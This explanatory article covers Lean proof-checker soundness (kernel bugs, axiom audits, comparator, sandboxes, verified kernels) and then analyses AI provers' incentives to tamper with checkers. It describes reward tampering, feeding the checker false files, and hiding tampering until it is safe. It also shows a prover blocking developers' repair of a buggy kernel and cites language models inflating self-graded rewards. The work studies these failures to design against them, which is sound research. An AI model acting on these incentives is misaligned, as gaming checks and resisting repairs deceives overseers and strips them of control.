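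Even when a Lean proof establishes the intended theorem, it may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was valid.

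Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the bound covers, while the closest Lean result needs five more because it sums a different series. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that people still have to referee the written proof. Such mismatches don't affect a prover with the validity target, because that target concerns only the formal proof.

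### Checking axioms and statements

An axiom audit would have exposed DeepSeek's invalid proofs, because `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms even when the front end fails to report the placeholder. GasStationManager ran a stricter checker on the published MiniF2F solutions of another prover, Kimina, and found that 11 used a tactic that proves a goal by running compiled code. Such a proof may be valid, but accepting it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

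The audit can't detect a kernel bug, because a buggy kernel can accept a proof of False that uses no suspicious axiom. It also helps to know which axioms normally appear in the audit's list. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems began to list the axiom of choice, although nobody had edited their files, because Lean had started to find a different proof of a routine fact about natural numbers. The change was harmless, since the axiom of choice is one of the three standard axioms, but it contradicted what the website said about the proofs.

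Soon after the DeepSeek case, Rute (2025) proposed a tool that would check the axioms and the statement together. He wrote that if it ever passed a theorem it shouldn't, people should be as shocked as they would be by a kernel bug. Lean now has such a tool, called comparator. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user supplies a challenge file that states the theorem, a solution file that may come from an untrusted source, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge, so it rejects a solution that proves an easier theorem of the same name or relies on a changed definition.

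That leaves people with much less to read, but they still have to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, because comparator can't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem.

### Sandboxes

Some people suggested removing or restricting programs inside Lean files, since the known kernel exploits all relied on them. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could bypass any front-end restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process.

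Comparator therefore runs untrusted code in a sandbox, which limits the code's access to the rest of the machine. The `lake check` command, added in Lean 4.35.0 in October 2026, also uses a sandbox. It exports a project and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. A working sandbox prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop a bogus proof that survives export as ordinary data, such as the Collatz disproof. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn that people could exploit the bug behind that disproof even against comparator. One of the six later fixes repaired another bug that could be exploited against comparator.

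Checking a proof under these conditions can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Paulson's objection to second checkers

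The reason for rechecking with nanoda is that an invalid proof that gets past one kernel will usually fail in another that different people wrote from scratch. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that such rechecking is worth much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which he published five days after the Collatz disproof, he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, nanoda had missed the error too. Paulson compared the practice to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either and that towing it caused the breakdown.

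Lean has to keep the complete proof term so that another program can recheck the proof, and this takes up memory. Paulson prefers an approach that Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. The kernel provides a small set of functions, one for each rule of inference, and the rest of the software can create theorems only by calling them, so nobody needs to store the proof. Conveniences such as recursive types then have to be built outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but mistakes there can't produce a contradiction. Systems that store proof terms tend to build these conveniences into the kernel instead, and Paulson blames this for the bug in Lean and for several in Rocq. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

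Lean's developers argue in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that proof terms add less overhead than people often assume, partly because Lean usually doesn't load those of finished theorems. De Moura defends their benefit by arguing that the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Two days after Paulson's post, he also reported that nanoda caught every mistake from the AI-assisted search. These mistakes seem to be the kind of case that Paulson had not been able to find, though they come from people hunting for bugs and not from a proof that anyone was relying on.

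How much a second kernel helps depends on where the bad proofs come from. An honest mistake is unlikely to hit a bug in one kernel, and much less likely to hit bugs in two. A prover searching for acceptance can target specific bugs, and the Collatz file shows that one file can exploit two bugs at once. Each additional kernel makes this harder, as long as the kernels are independent. Lean4lean, the checker that *Lean4Lean* describes, would not have helped against the official kernel's bug, because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported the faulty code from that kernel. According to Breitner, a public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries by December 2026.

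Some of the work on kernel design in Lean has moved in Paulson's direction. In August, Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's self-referential types from five very basic ones and proves, as ordinary theorems, the rules that the kernel otherwise handles itself. Lean's developers are also simplifying its logic to make checkers easier to write.

### Verified kernels

Breitner thought the real fix was a checker proved never to accept a false statement. He first tried something slightly different. On 30 July 2026 he asked Claude to build a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory, so that each accepted proof would come with its own guarantee even if the checker had bugs. The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave up on it.

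A single proof covers every run of con-leche, the checker that came out of this work. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean in set theory, where every Lean expression stands for a set and a proof of a statement stands for a member of that statement's set. False stands for the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. The guarantee does not slow con-leche, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

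The theorem rules out con-leche accepting a statement that is false in the set-theoretic model, but con-leche could still accept a true statement by a step that Lean's official rules forbid. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it leaves a narrow gap between Valid and C for the validity target as defined here.

The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. According to *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

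This is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, but only a mistake of the particular kind that the bug fails to catch. Anyone can also recheck the proof with other kernels.

A proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the compiler that translates it into machine instructions or the runtime, the supporting code it runs with. Both belong to Lean, and the faulty string function shows that such code can have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and to prove with the tool Aeneas that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the compilers or runtimes of both languages have the same bug, so checking a proof with both programs gives strong protection against accepting an invalid proof because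 of such a bug.

Lean now comes with both of these, as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and `lake check --paranoid` runs all four. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer. None of this can guarantee that the hardware works, so the practical defence is to repeat the check on different machines, since the same random fault is unlikely to occur twice.

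### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Five weeks after de Moura announced the verified kernels, Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people checked it with con-leche within hours. Sutherland posted results the same day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The official kernel and lean4lean accepted every file, and nanoda and con-leche accepted the full exported proof. He confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition in the library. Nanoda's separate check of the export mattered because nanoda is a Rust program, and he had compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the faulty string function.

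The Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four questions and declared the proof correct the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages had also accepted it. To check the statement, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the statement in that file.

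People took longer to understand the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, got the same result, and began writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. As he says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't fully prove.

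## When tampering with the checker pays

To fake the verdict on the Riemann proof, someone would have had to alter dozens of computers belonging to different people. A prover in training usually has a single checker running on its developers' machines, and may find a way to alter it. Whether the prover has a reason to do so depends on what it optimizes.

Suppose a prover has time for only one attempt at a formal statement T. If it searches honestly, it has a 0.3 probability of finding a valid proof, which the checker will accept. It can instead try to make the checker accept every file, and then submit a bogus proof. Tampering leads to acceptance with probability 0.9 but never yields a valid proof.

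The 0.9 is arbitrary, but 0.3 is plausible for hard problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a budget of $50 for each. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 30% of them in Lean.

| Course of action | Chance of a valid proof | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest search | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampering without safeguards | 0 | 0.9 |
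| Tampering when safeguards stop 70% of attempts | 0 | 0.27 |
| Tampering when safeguards stop 50% of attempts | 0 | 0.45 |

Without safeguards, a prover with the validity target prefers honest search to tampering (0.3 to 0), while a prover with the verdict target prefers tampering to honest search (0.9 to 0.3). Their preferences can differ this way even when they have the same abilities and the same beliefs about the checker.

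### Safeguards

If safeguards stop 70% of attempts, tampering succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. That is slightly worse than honest search, so the prover with the verdict target now searches honestly too. But the safeguards only deter tampering. A more capable prover might get past them half the time, which would raise its chance of success to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and make tampering the better choice again. A prover with the validity target scores 0 for tampering, however skilled at it the prover becomes.

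Greater capability doesn't always favour tampering, because it also improves honest search. If the chance of finding a proof is p, safeguards have to stop more than a fraction 1 − p/0.9 of tampering attempts to make honest search the better option. That is two thirds when p is 0.3, but about 97% when p is 0.03. Some problems are that hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. If T has no proof, honest search cannot succeed, so tampering is the better option whenever it has any chance of success.

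A prover with enough time could also search first and tamper only if it finds nothing. With the stronger safeguards, this gives it a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.27 ≈ 0.49 chance of acceptance. Blocking attempts doesn't deter this prover, since it loses nothing by trying, but a penalty might. If an accepted proof is worth 1 and a blocked attempt carries a penalty of c, an attempt has an expected value of 0.27 − 0.7c, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.39.

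But a penalty for getting caught is also a reason to avoid detection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a smart agent that maximizes reward would consider what happens if its operators notice the tampering. To avoid suspicion, it might earn reward in the ordinary way until it could tamper safely. If so, a prover's clean record under strong safeguards is weak evidence of what it would do if it could defeat them. The argument assumes a system that optimizes reward, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such systems.

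The safeguards in recent tests of provers are fairly strong, partly because a prover has to submit so little. In Adamczewski's tests, each model worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of Lean, the mathematical library and the statement. A model could have altered these copies but would have gained nothing, because only the text of its proof left the container, and separate containers compiled and checked that text. Adamczewski and Bloom used a similar arrangement with comparator, and they list the kernel, comparator itself and its sandbox as the parts one still has to trust. However, *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents using proof assistants sometimes try to get the testing software to report success on unfinished tasks.

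Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, and they prefer agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper. Under the *Non-Adversarial Principle*, a design rule proposed on the Alignment Forum, such barriers are a fallback, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor. If designers rely on an AI searching for a way out and finding none, they have to worry about strategies they never imagined. A prover whose only output is a text file has fewer options than an agent with internet access, but two kernels accepted the Collatz disproof, which was a Lean file.

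### Causal influence diagrams

Nobody knows the real probabilities for calculations like these. A causal influence diagram shows which motives are possible without them. A square stands for a decision, a circle for some other feature of the situation, and a diamond for what the agent optimizes. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. A simple diagram for a prover has four nodes:

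- A, a square, is what the prover does.
- S, a circle, is the state of the world, including the file the prover submits.
- Θ, also a circle, is the checker.
- R, a diamond, is the reward.

Two paths lead from the decision to the reward:

$$A \to S \to R \qquad\qquad A \to \Theta \to R$$

A prover can get its reward by the path through S, by writing a better proof, or by the path through Θ, by altering the checker. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* uses green for the kind of path that designers want and red for the other kind. A realistic diagram would have more nodes. In Vamshi and Yang's tree search, for example, a server runs Lean and sends back a message about success, errors and any `sorry`. That message would need its own node between the checker and the reward, and a prover might be able to alter it too.

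When a prover's target is validity, the diamond is Valid(s, T) instead of R. The prover may still be able to alter the checker, so the arrow from A to Θ remains, but no arrow leads from Θ to the diamond.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a causal diagram with one decision, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the reward, so controlling it gains the agent nothing.

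They also proved that whenever there is such a path, some choice of probabilities makes X worth controlling, though other choices may not. The arrow from A to Θ means that the prover might be able to alter the checker, but the checker might be on a chip that nobody can rewrite, or it might already accept every file, which would make altering it pointless. So a diagram can never prove that an agent has an instrumental goal, and it can rule one out only if it includes every real influence.

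With probabilities, one can test for an incentive directly. *Agent Incentives* defines it by a thought experiment: keep the agent's best course of action, but give X alone the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an incentive to control X if this changes its expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here U is the total reward, and the subscript marks the change to X. Without safeguards, the best action for the verdict target is tampering, with an expected reward of 0.9. If an unaltered checker read the bogus file instead, the reward would fall to 0. With safeguards that stop 70% of tampering attempts, the best action is honest search, with an expected reward of 0.3. If the file were read by the checker as a tampering attempt would have left it, the expected reward would rise to about 0.49, because an altered checker would accept even a failed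 draft. So the prover has an incentive to control the checker even when its best action is to leave the checker alone. For the validity target, the expected reward is 0.3 whichever checker reads the file.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives from intentions. An incentive exists if an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control over a variable, while an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. If safeguards deter a prover from altering its checker, it still has the incentive to do so but doesn't intend to. A prover that does alter its checker has the same diagram, because diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is.

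If the prover can try again after a rejection, the diagram needs a second decision. The checker's answer informs that decision, so a directed path now runs from the first decision through the checker and the second decision to a valid proof. Everitt and colleagues' result about direct learning rests on the rule that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. A prover with the validity target might therefore have a reason to repair a bug in its checker or extend a time limit, perhaps without permission.

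### Changing the reward function

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where S is the state of the world and Θ is a parameter that fixes which reward function is in force. In most reinforcement learning problems Θ is constant, but here the agent's actions can change it.

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two parameters, each either 1 or −1, determine the reward:

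$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

At the start, the parameters wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them. Two other tiles flip the parameters when the agent stands on them.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. If the user corrects the parameters and the agent does the intended task, the agent earns 1 per time step. If it avoids the user and delivers only the rocks, it earns 2. If it sets both parameters to 1 and delivers everything, it earns 3, although the intended reward function values this outcome at 1 − 2 = −1. Over a long enough run, an agent that maximizes the reward it observes will change the parameters and collect the rocks as well as the diamond.

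Everitt and colleagues' Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The claim is hedged because it rests on a path in a diagram, and an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state, for instance, has no such goal. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter found that a standard agent quickly learned to tamper in an earlier version of the grid, where it could change the rules by pushing words around. It collected more reward than an agent that left the rules alone but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

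For a prover, S includes the submitted file, and Θ is Lean with its scoring script. Stepping on a parameter tile corresponds to replacing the kernel with one that accepts everything. Avoiding the user corresponds to stopping the developers from installing a repair. Everitt and colleagues count both of the agent's actions as tampering, because the designers assumed it would do neither. By the same standard, a prover that relies on a soundness bug and blocks the repair has tampered with its checker, even if it never edits the program.

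### Changing what the checker reads

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four tiles near the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, without having to move a real diamond.

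Everitt and colleagues model this with a second parameter, which determines how the state of the world produces an observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Some changes to this relationship are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. A path runs from the agent's action through Θᴼ and the observation to the reward, so a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function (Claim 6).

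A prover could do this by making the checker read a different file, such as a correct proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The checker would rightly accept it, and the training software would credit the prover with a proof of T. Or the prover could replace the file that states T with one that states an easier theorem. Either way, the prover meets the verdict and reward targets but misses the validity and program targets. A verified kernel like con-leche does not prevent either attack, because it correctly checks whatever file it receives. The defence is to control which files reach the kernel, as comparator does.

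Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function stays intact. It still differs from submitting a bogus proof that exploits a kernel bug, because input tampering requires the prover to interfere with how information reaches the checker.

In the grid, the fake diamonds also obstruct the agent's view, so an agent that needs accurate observations to plan has some reason not to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. A prover is usually in that position, because it can send the checker a false file and still read its own draft.

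### The delusion box

The input problem goes back to a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. Each action has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that programs the box. The environment produces an observation, and the box applies a function d to it before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

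A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau estimated how sure of the box's existence the agent must be before it does this. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not trying it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

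$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

For an agent that expects an average of 0.3 from honest work, the threshold is about 59%. The agent may use the box before reaching that threshold because the assumption about a world without the box is generous. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau mostly call them "arguments".

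Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. They assume that manipulation is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r < 1. An honest step then immediately gives the agent at least 1 − r less reward than manipulation would, and the agent can't make up the loss later. The result doesn't cover cases where safeguards often stop a prover from manipulating the checker, since manipulation then doesn't always work.

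They also trained two small language models using the models' own grades as the reward. On a summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades, but it still got about 75% of arithmetic problems right. A model can do honest work and also manipulate its grade, like a prover that searches first and tampers if the search fails.

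*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), includes a delusion box in which an agent has to water tomatoes but can also step onto a tile that makes all of them look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models in a text version. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.3, but its hidden score, which measures the real task, averaged only 3.4. Çağatan and Zhao hadn't told the models the goal or how the reward worked, so the gap may partly reflect confusion.

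Another of Ring and Orseau's agents seeks a goal instead of reward, but it too would use the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes. A prover with the goal "see a message that the proof is valid" would have the same weakness. The validity target avoids this weakness, because changing what the prover sees doesn't turn an invalid string into a proof.

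## Judging future outcomes by the present reward function

Few tasks have a target as definite as validity. For most, designers have only an implemented reward function, which a capable agent might alter. They can still remove the agent's main reason for altering it by changing which version of the function the agent uses to plan.

At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions to maximize

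$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where m is the last time step. The reward function in force at time t scores the state at time t, so the agent can raise the total by arranging for a more generous function later. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative current-RF optimization, with RF short for reward function. The agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the function in force now:

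$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The agent can't change Θₖ, because that function is already in place when the agent acts. It may be able to change later functions, but they no longer appear in the sum.

Suppose again that the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the present reward function wrongly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The table shows what three plans are worth per time step once the objects are in place.

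| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Let the user correct the parameters, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both parameters to 1, deliver everything | 3 | 1 |

A standard agent prefers to tamper because that plan brings the most reward. A current-RF agent evaluates the same outcome with the present reward function, which penalizes the diamond, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent gains nothing by changing the parameters. But because the present function is wrong, the agent still prefers the wrong plan.

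### Gödel machines and other early versions

Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of agents tampering with their reward functions. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, the measure of success that it maximizes. It can make a change only after finding a formal proof that making the change now would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The machine measures utility with its present utility function, so it can adopt a new one only if the new one is provably better by the old one.

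The machine protects these proofs much as Milner's kernel design does. Its programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't insert an incorrect theorem.

In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of the reward signals that reach the machine from outside. Such a machine has no reason to rewrite its utility function, but it may have a reason to take over whatever sends the signals. One of his sample tasks is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for a reward that shrinks with the time needed to find and verify the proof. If the reward arrived as a signal from a separate checker, faking the signal would presumably count as success.

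In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that apply their own utility function to the history of their actions and observations instead of receiving a reward signal. The same year, Orseau and Ring studied idealized agents that choose their own next program and judge every candidate by their present standards.

One of Orseau and Ring's test cases shows that such an agent may still modify itself drastically. According to the Alignment Forum page on the *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent in this case can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to choose any further actions. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, because no other option yields as much. Judging outcomes by the present reward function removes the agent's incentive to swap its goal for an easier one, but the agent still has an incentive to make other changes that serve its present goal.

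Bill Hibbard proved a version of the basic result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow afterwards, and it switches policies only if the new one is strictly better by its present utility function. The present policy already picks the best available combination of action and later policy after every possible observation. Another policy could be strictly better only if it did better after at least one of those observations, so the agent never switches and it keeps its utility function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program.

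*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) later presented current-RF optimization as a general remedy and noted that it is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. A prover can know most of its reward function because Lean's source code is public.

### Agents that foresee a change of reward function

A current-RF agent changes its plans when its reward function changes. It might spend Monday pushing rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected overnight, and spend Tuesday pushing the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent, and they distinguish agents that take the inconsistency into account when planning from those that don't.

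A TI-considering agent takes into account how changes to its reward function would affect its later actions. It works backwards from the last time step, calculating what it would do at each point under every reward function it might have by then. In the grid, it foresees that a correction to its reward function would make it deliver the diamond, which the present function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and delivers the rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to preserve their goals for this reason.

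A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later actions will follow the present reward function, although they will follow whatever function is in force by then. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea to design agents that don't resist interruption. In the grid, this agent sets out to collect rocks. It has no reason to avoid the user's tile directly below its starting point, so it crosses the tile and the user corrects the parameters. From then on the agent plans with the corrected function and delivers the diamond.

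That success depends partly on the layout of the grid. If the user stood in a far corner, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would probably deliver the rocks.

Everitt and colleagues state what each kind of agent may want to do to its reward function under three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
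- It is uninformative, which means that it reveals nothing about how the world will change.
- It is state-based, which means that the score of a future state depends on that state alone and not on which reward function is then in force.

If the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for it is to preserve it (Claim 2). The agent can tolerate changes that wouldn't lead it to act against the present function, such as doubling every reward. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided the function is private and state-based (Claim 3). This result doesn't require the function to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it won't look at later reward functions.

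A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, but that doesn't mean it will protect it. If deleting the reward function freed disk space that the agent needed, it would have no reason not to delete it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 paper in which Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found a similar weakness in an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't anticipate the effects of modifying itself and may therefore modify itself out of indifference.

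According to Everitt and colleagues, the better kind depends on whether the agent's protecting its reward function from accidents matters more than its letting people change it. Designers may also get one kind without choosing it. SARSA is a learning algorithm that estimates an action's value from the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it seem to produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning uses the next action it currently estimates to be best, whether or not the agent takes it, and seems to produce TI-ignoring agents.

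### A prover that plans with its present checker

Everitt and colleagues don't discuss proof checkers, so this example extends their results. Let Θₖ be Lean and its scoring script as they are now, and suppose the prover has a 0.3 chance of finding a valid proof. If it replaces the kernel and submits a bogus proof, it scores 0, because the present kernel would reject that proof. Honest search has an expected score of 0.3, so the prover leaves the kernel alone. But if it knows of a bug that makes the present kernel accept the bogus proof, submitting that proof scores 1.

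Current-RF optimization thus changes the prover's target from the checker's verdict to the checker's program, but not to the formal property itself. A prover that planned with Lean's kernel as it was on 25 July 2026 would still have counted the Collatz disproof as a success.

Even this much depends on which software the designers treat as the reward function. The training code that assigns the reward may be a few lines that read a message from Lean. If the designers include only those lines in Θₖ, Lean counts as part of the state of the world. A prover could then alter Lean, get a favourable message, and score 1 by the present reward function. To remove that incentive, the designers have to include the whole checker in Θₖ.

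The difference between the two kinds of current-RF agent matters when developers want to repair a bug. Suppose the prover has found a bug that lets it "prove" anything, and the developers plan to install a repaired kernel tonight. The prover will attempt ten more theorems, one a day. If the bug stays, the prover can submit ten bogus proofs, which the present kernel would score at 10. If the developers repair it, the prover will plan with the new kernel from tomorrow and search for valid proofs. The present kernel would score the results at about 10 × 0.3 = 3.

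A TI-considering prover therefore has a reason to block the repair, since doing so gains it about 7 proofs. A TI-ignoring prover plans as if it would keep submitting bogus proofs whether or not the kernel is repaired. The present kernel scores those proofs at 10 either way, so the prover gains nothing by blocking the repair. Tomorrow it will plan with the repaired kernel.

The advantage reverses if the present kernel is sound and someone is about to install a faulty one. The TI-considering prover has an incentive to prevent this, while the TI-ignoring prover would let it happen and then exploit the fault. A prover with only one attempt makes no later choices, so the two kinds behave alike.

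The privacy assumption is doubtful for a checker because people act on its verdicts. They build on accepted theorems and decide which provers should get more computing time. Suppose the developers give extra computing time to any prover with an accepted proof on the first day, which raises its chance of finding a proof on the second day from 0.3 to 0.5. With honest search, the prover expects 0.3 proofs on the first day and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36 on the second, or 0.66 in total. If it can also make the checker accept everything while searching just as hard, it is certain to get the extra time and expects to find 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 valid proofs, all of which the original kernel would accept.

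So even a TI-ignoring prover could have a reason to tamper. A TI-considering prover would notice that it would stop searching for valid proofs if the lenient kernel were still in place on the second day, so it would do better to restore the original kernel overnight, after the developers had recorded the verdict.

The other assumptions can fail too. A prover might change its checker just to see how quickly the developers noticed, which would make the reward function informative. And if the scoring script gave 1 whenever the checker installed at the time accepted the proof, the reward wouldn't be state-based, and the prover would again be optimizing for the checker's verdict.

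### Rewards based on beliefs

Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent input tampering. If a prover makes the checker read a correct proof of 1 + 1 = 2 instead of the prover's file, the present checker will accept that proof, just as a later one would.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. He cares about the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid illusions about them.

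In the simpler of his two worked examples, the world contains a bit that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the bit's next value. It can observe the bit or use a delusion box to set its own observation. An agent that keeps watching the bit is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. An agent that keeps the delusion box on loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the box off.

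Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't establish a general theorem. The agent needs observations only because the world is partly random. In a fully predictable world, it would lose nothing by blocking its observations once it had learned an accurate model.

Everitt and colleagues write the reward as R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to make predictions. For a prover, the reward could be its confidence that the submitted string is valid. In the earlier example of a draft with a 50% chance of being valid, an honest check raises the prover's confidence to about 99.9% if the draft passes and lowers it to about 1% if the draft fails, so its expected confidence is still 50%.

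If the prover knowingly rigs a check, its confidence stays at 50%, so it gains nothing by faking evidence. Genuine evidence does help, because the prover can discard a draft that fails and write another.

It could instead alter the part of itself that forms beliefs, so that it became certain of every draft. Everitt and colleagues call this part the predictive model, and they treat it much as they treat the reward function. The agent scores future situations with the beliefs that its present model would form, so becoming overconfident later gains it nothing. They make two claims, both of which assume that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private:

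- A TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8).
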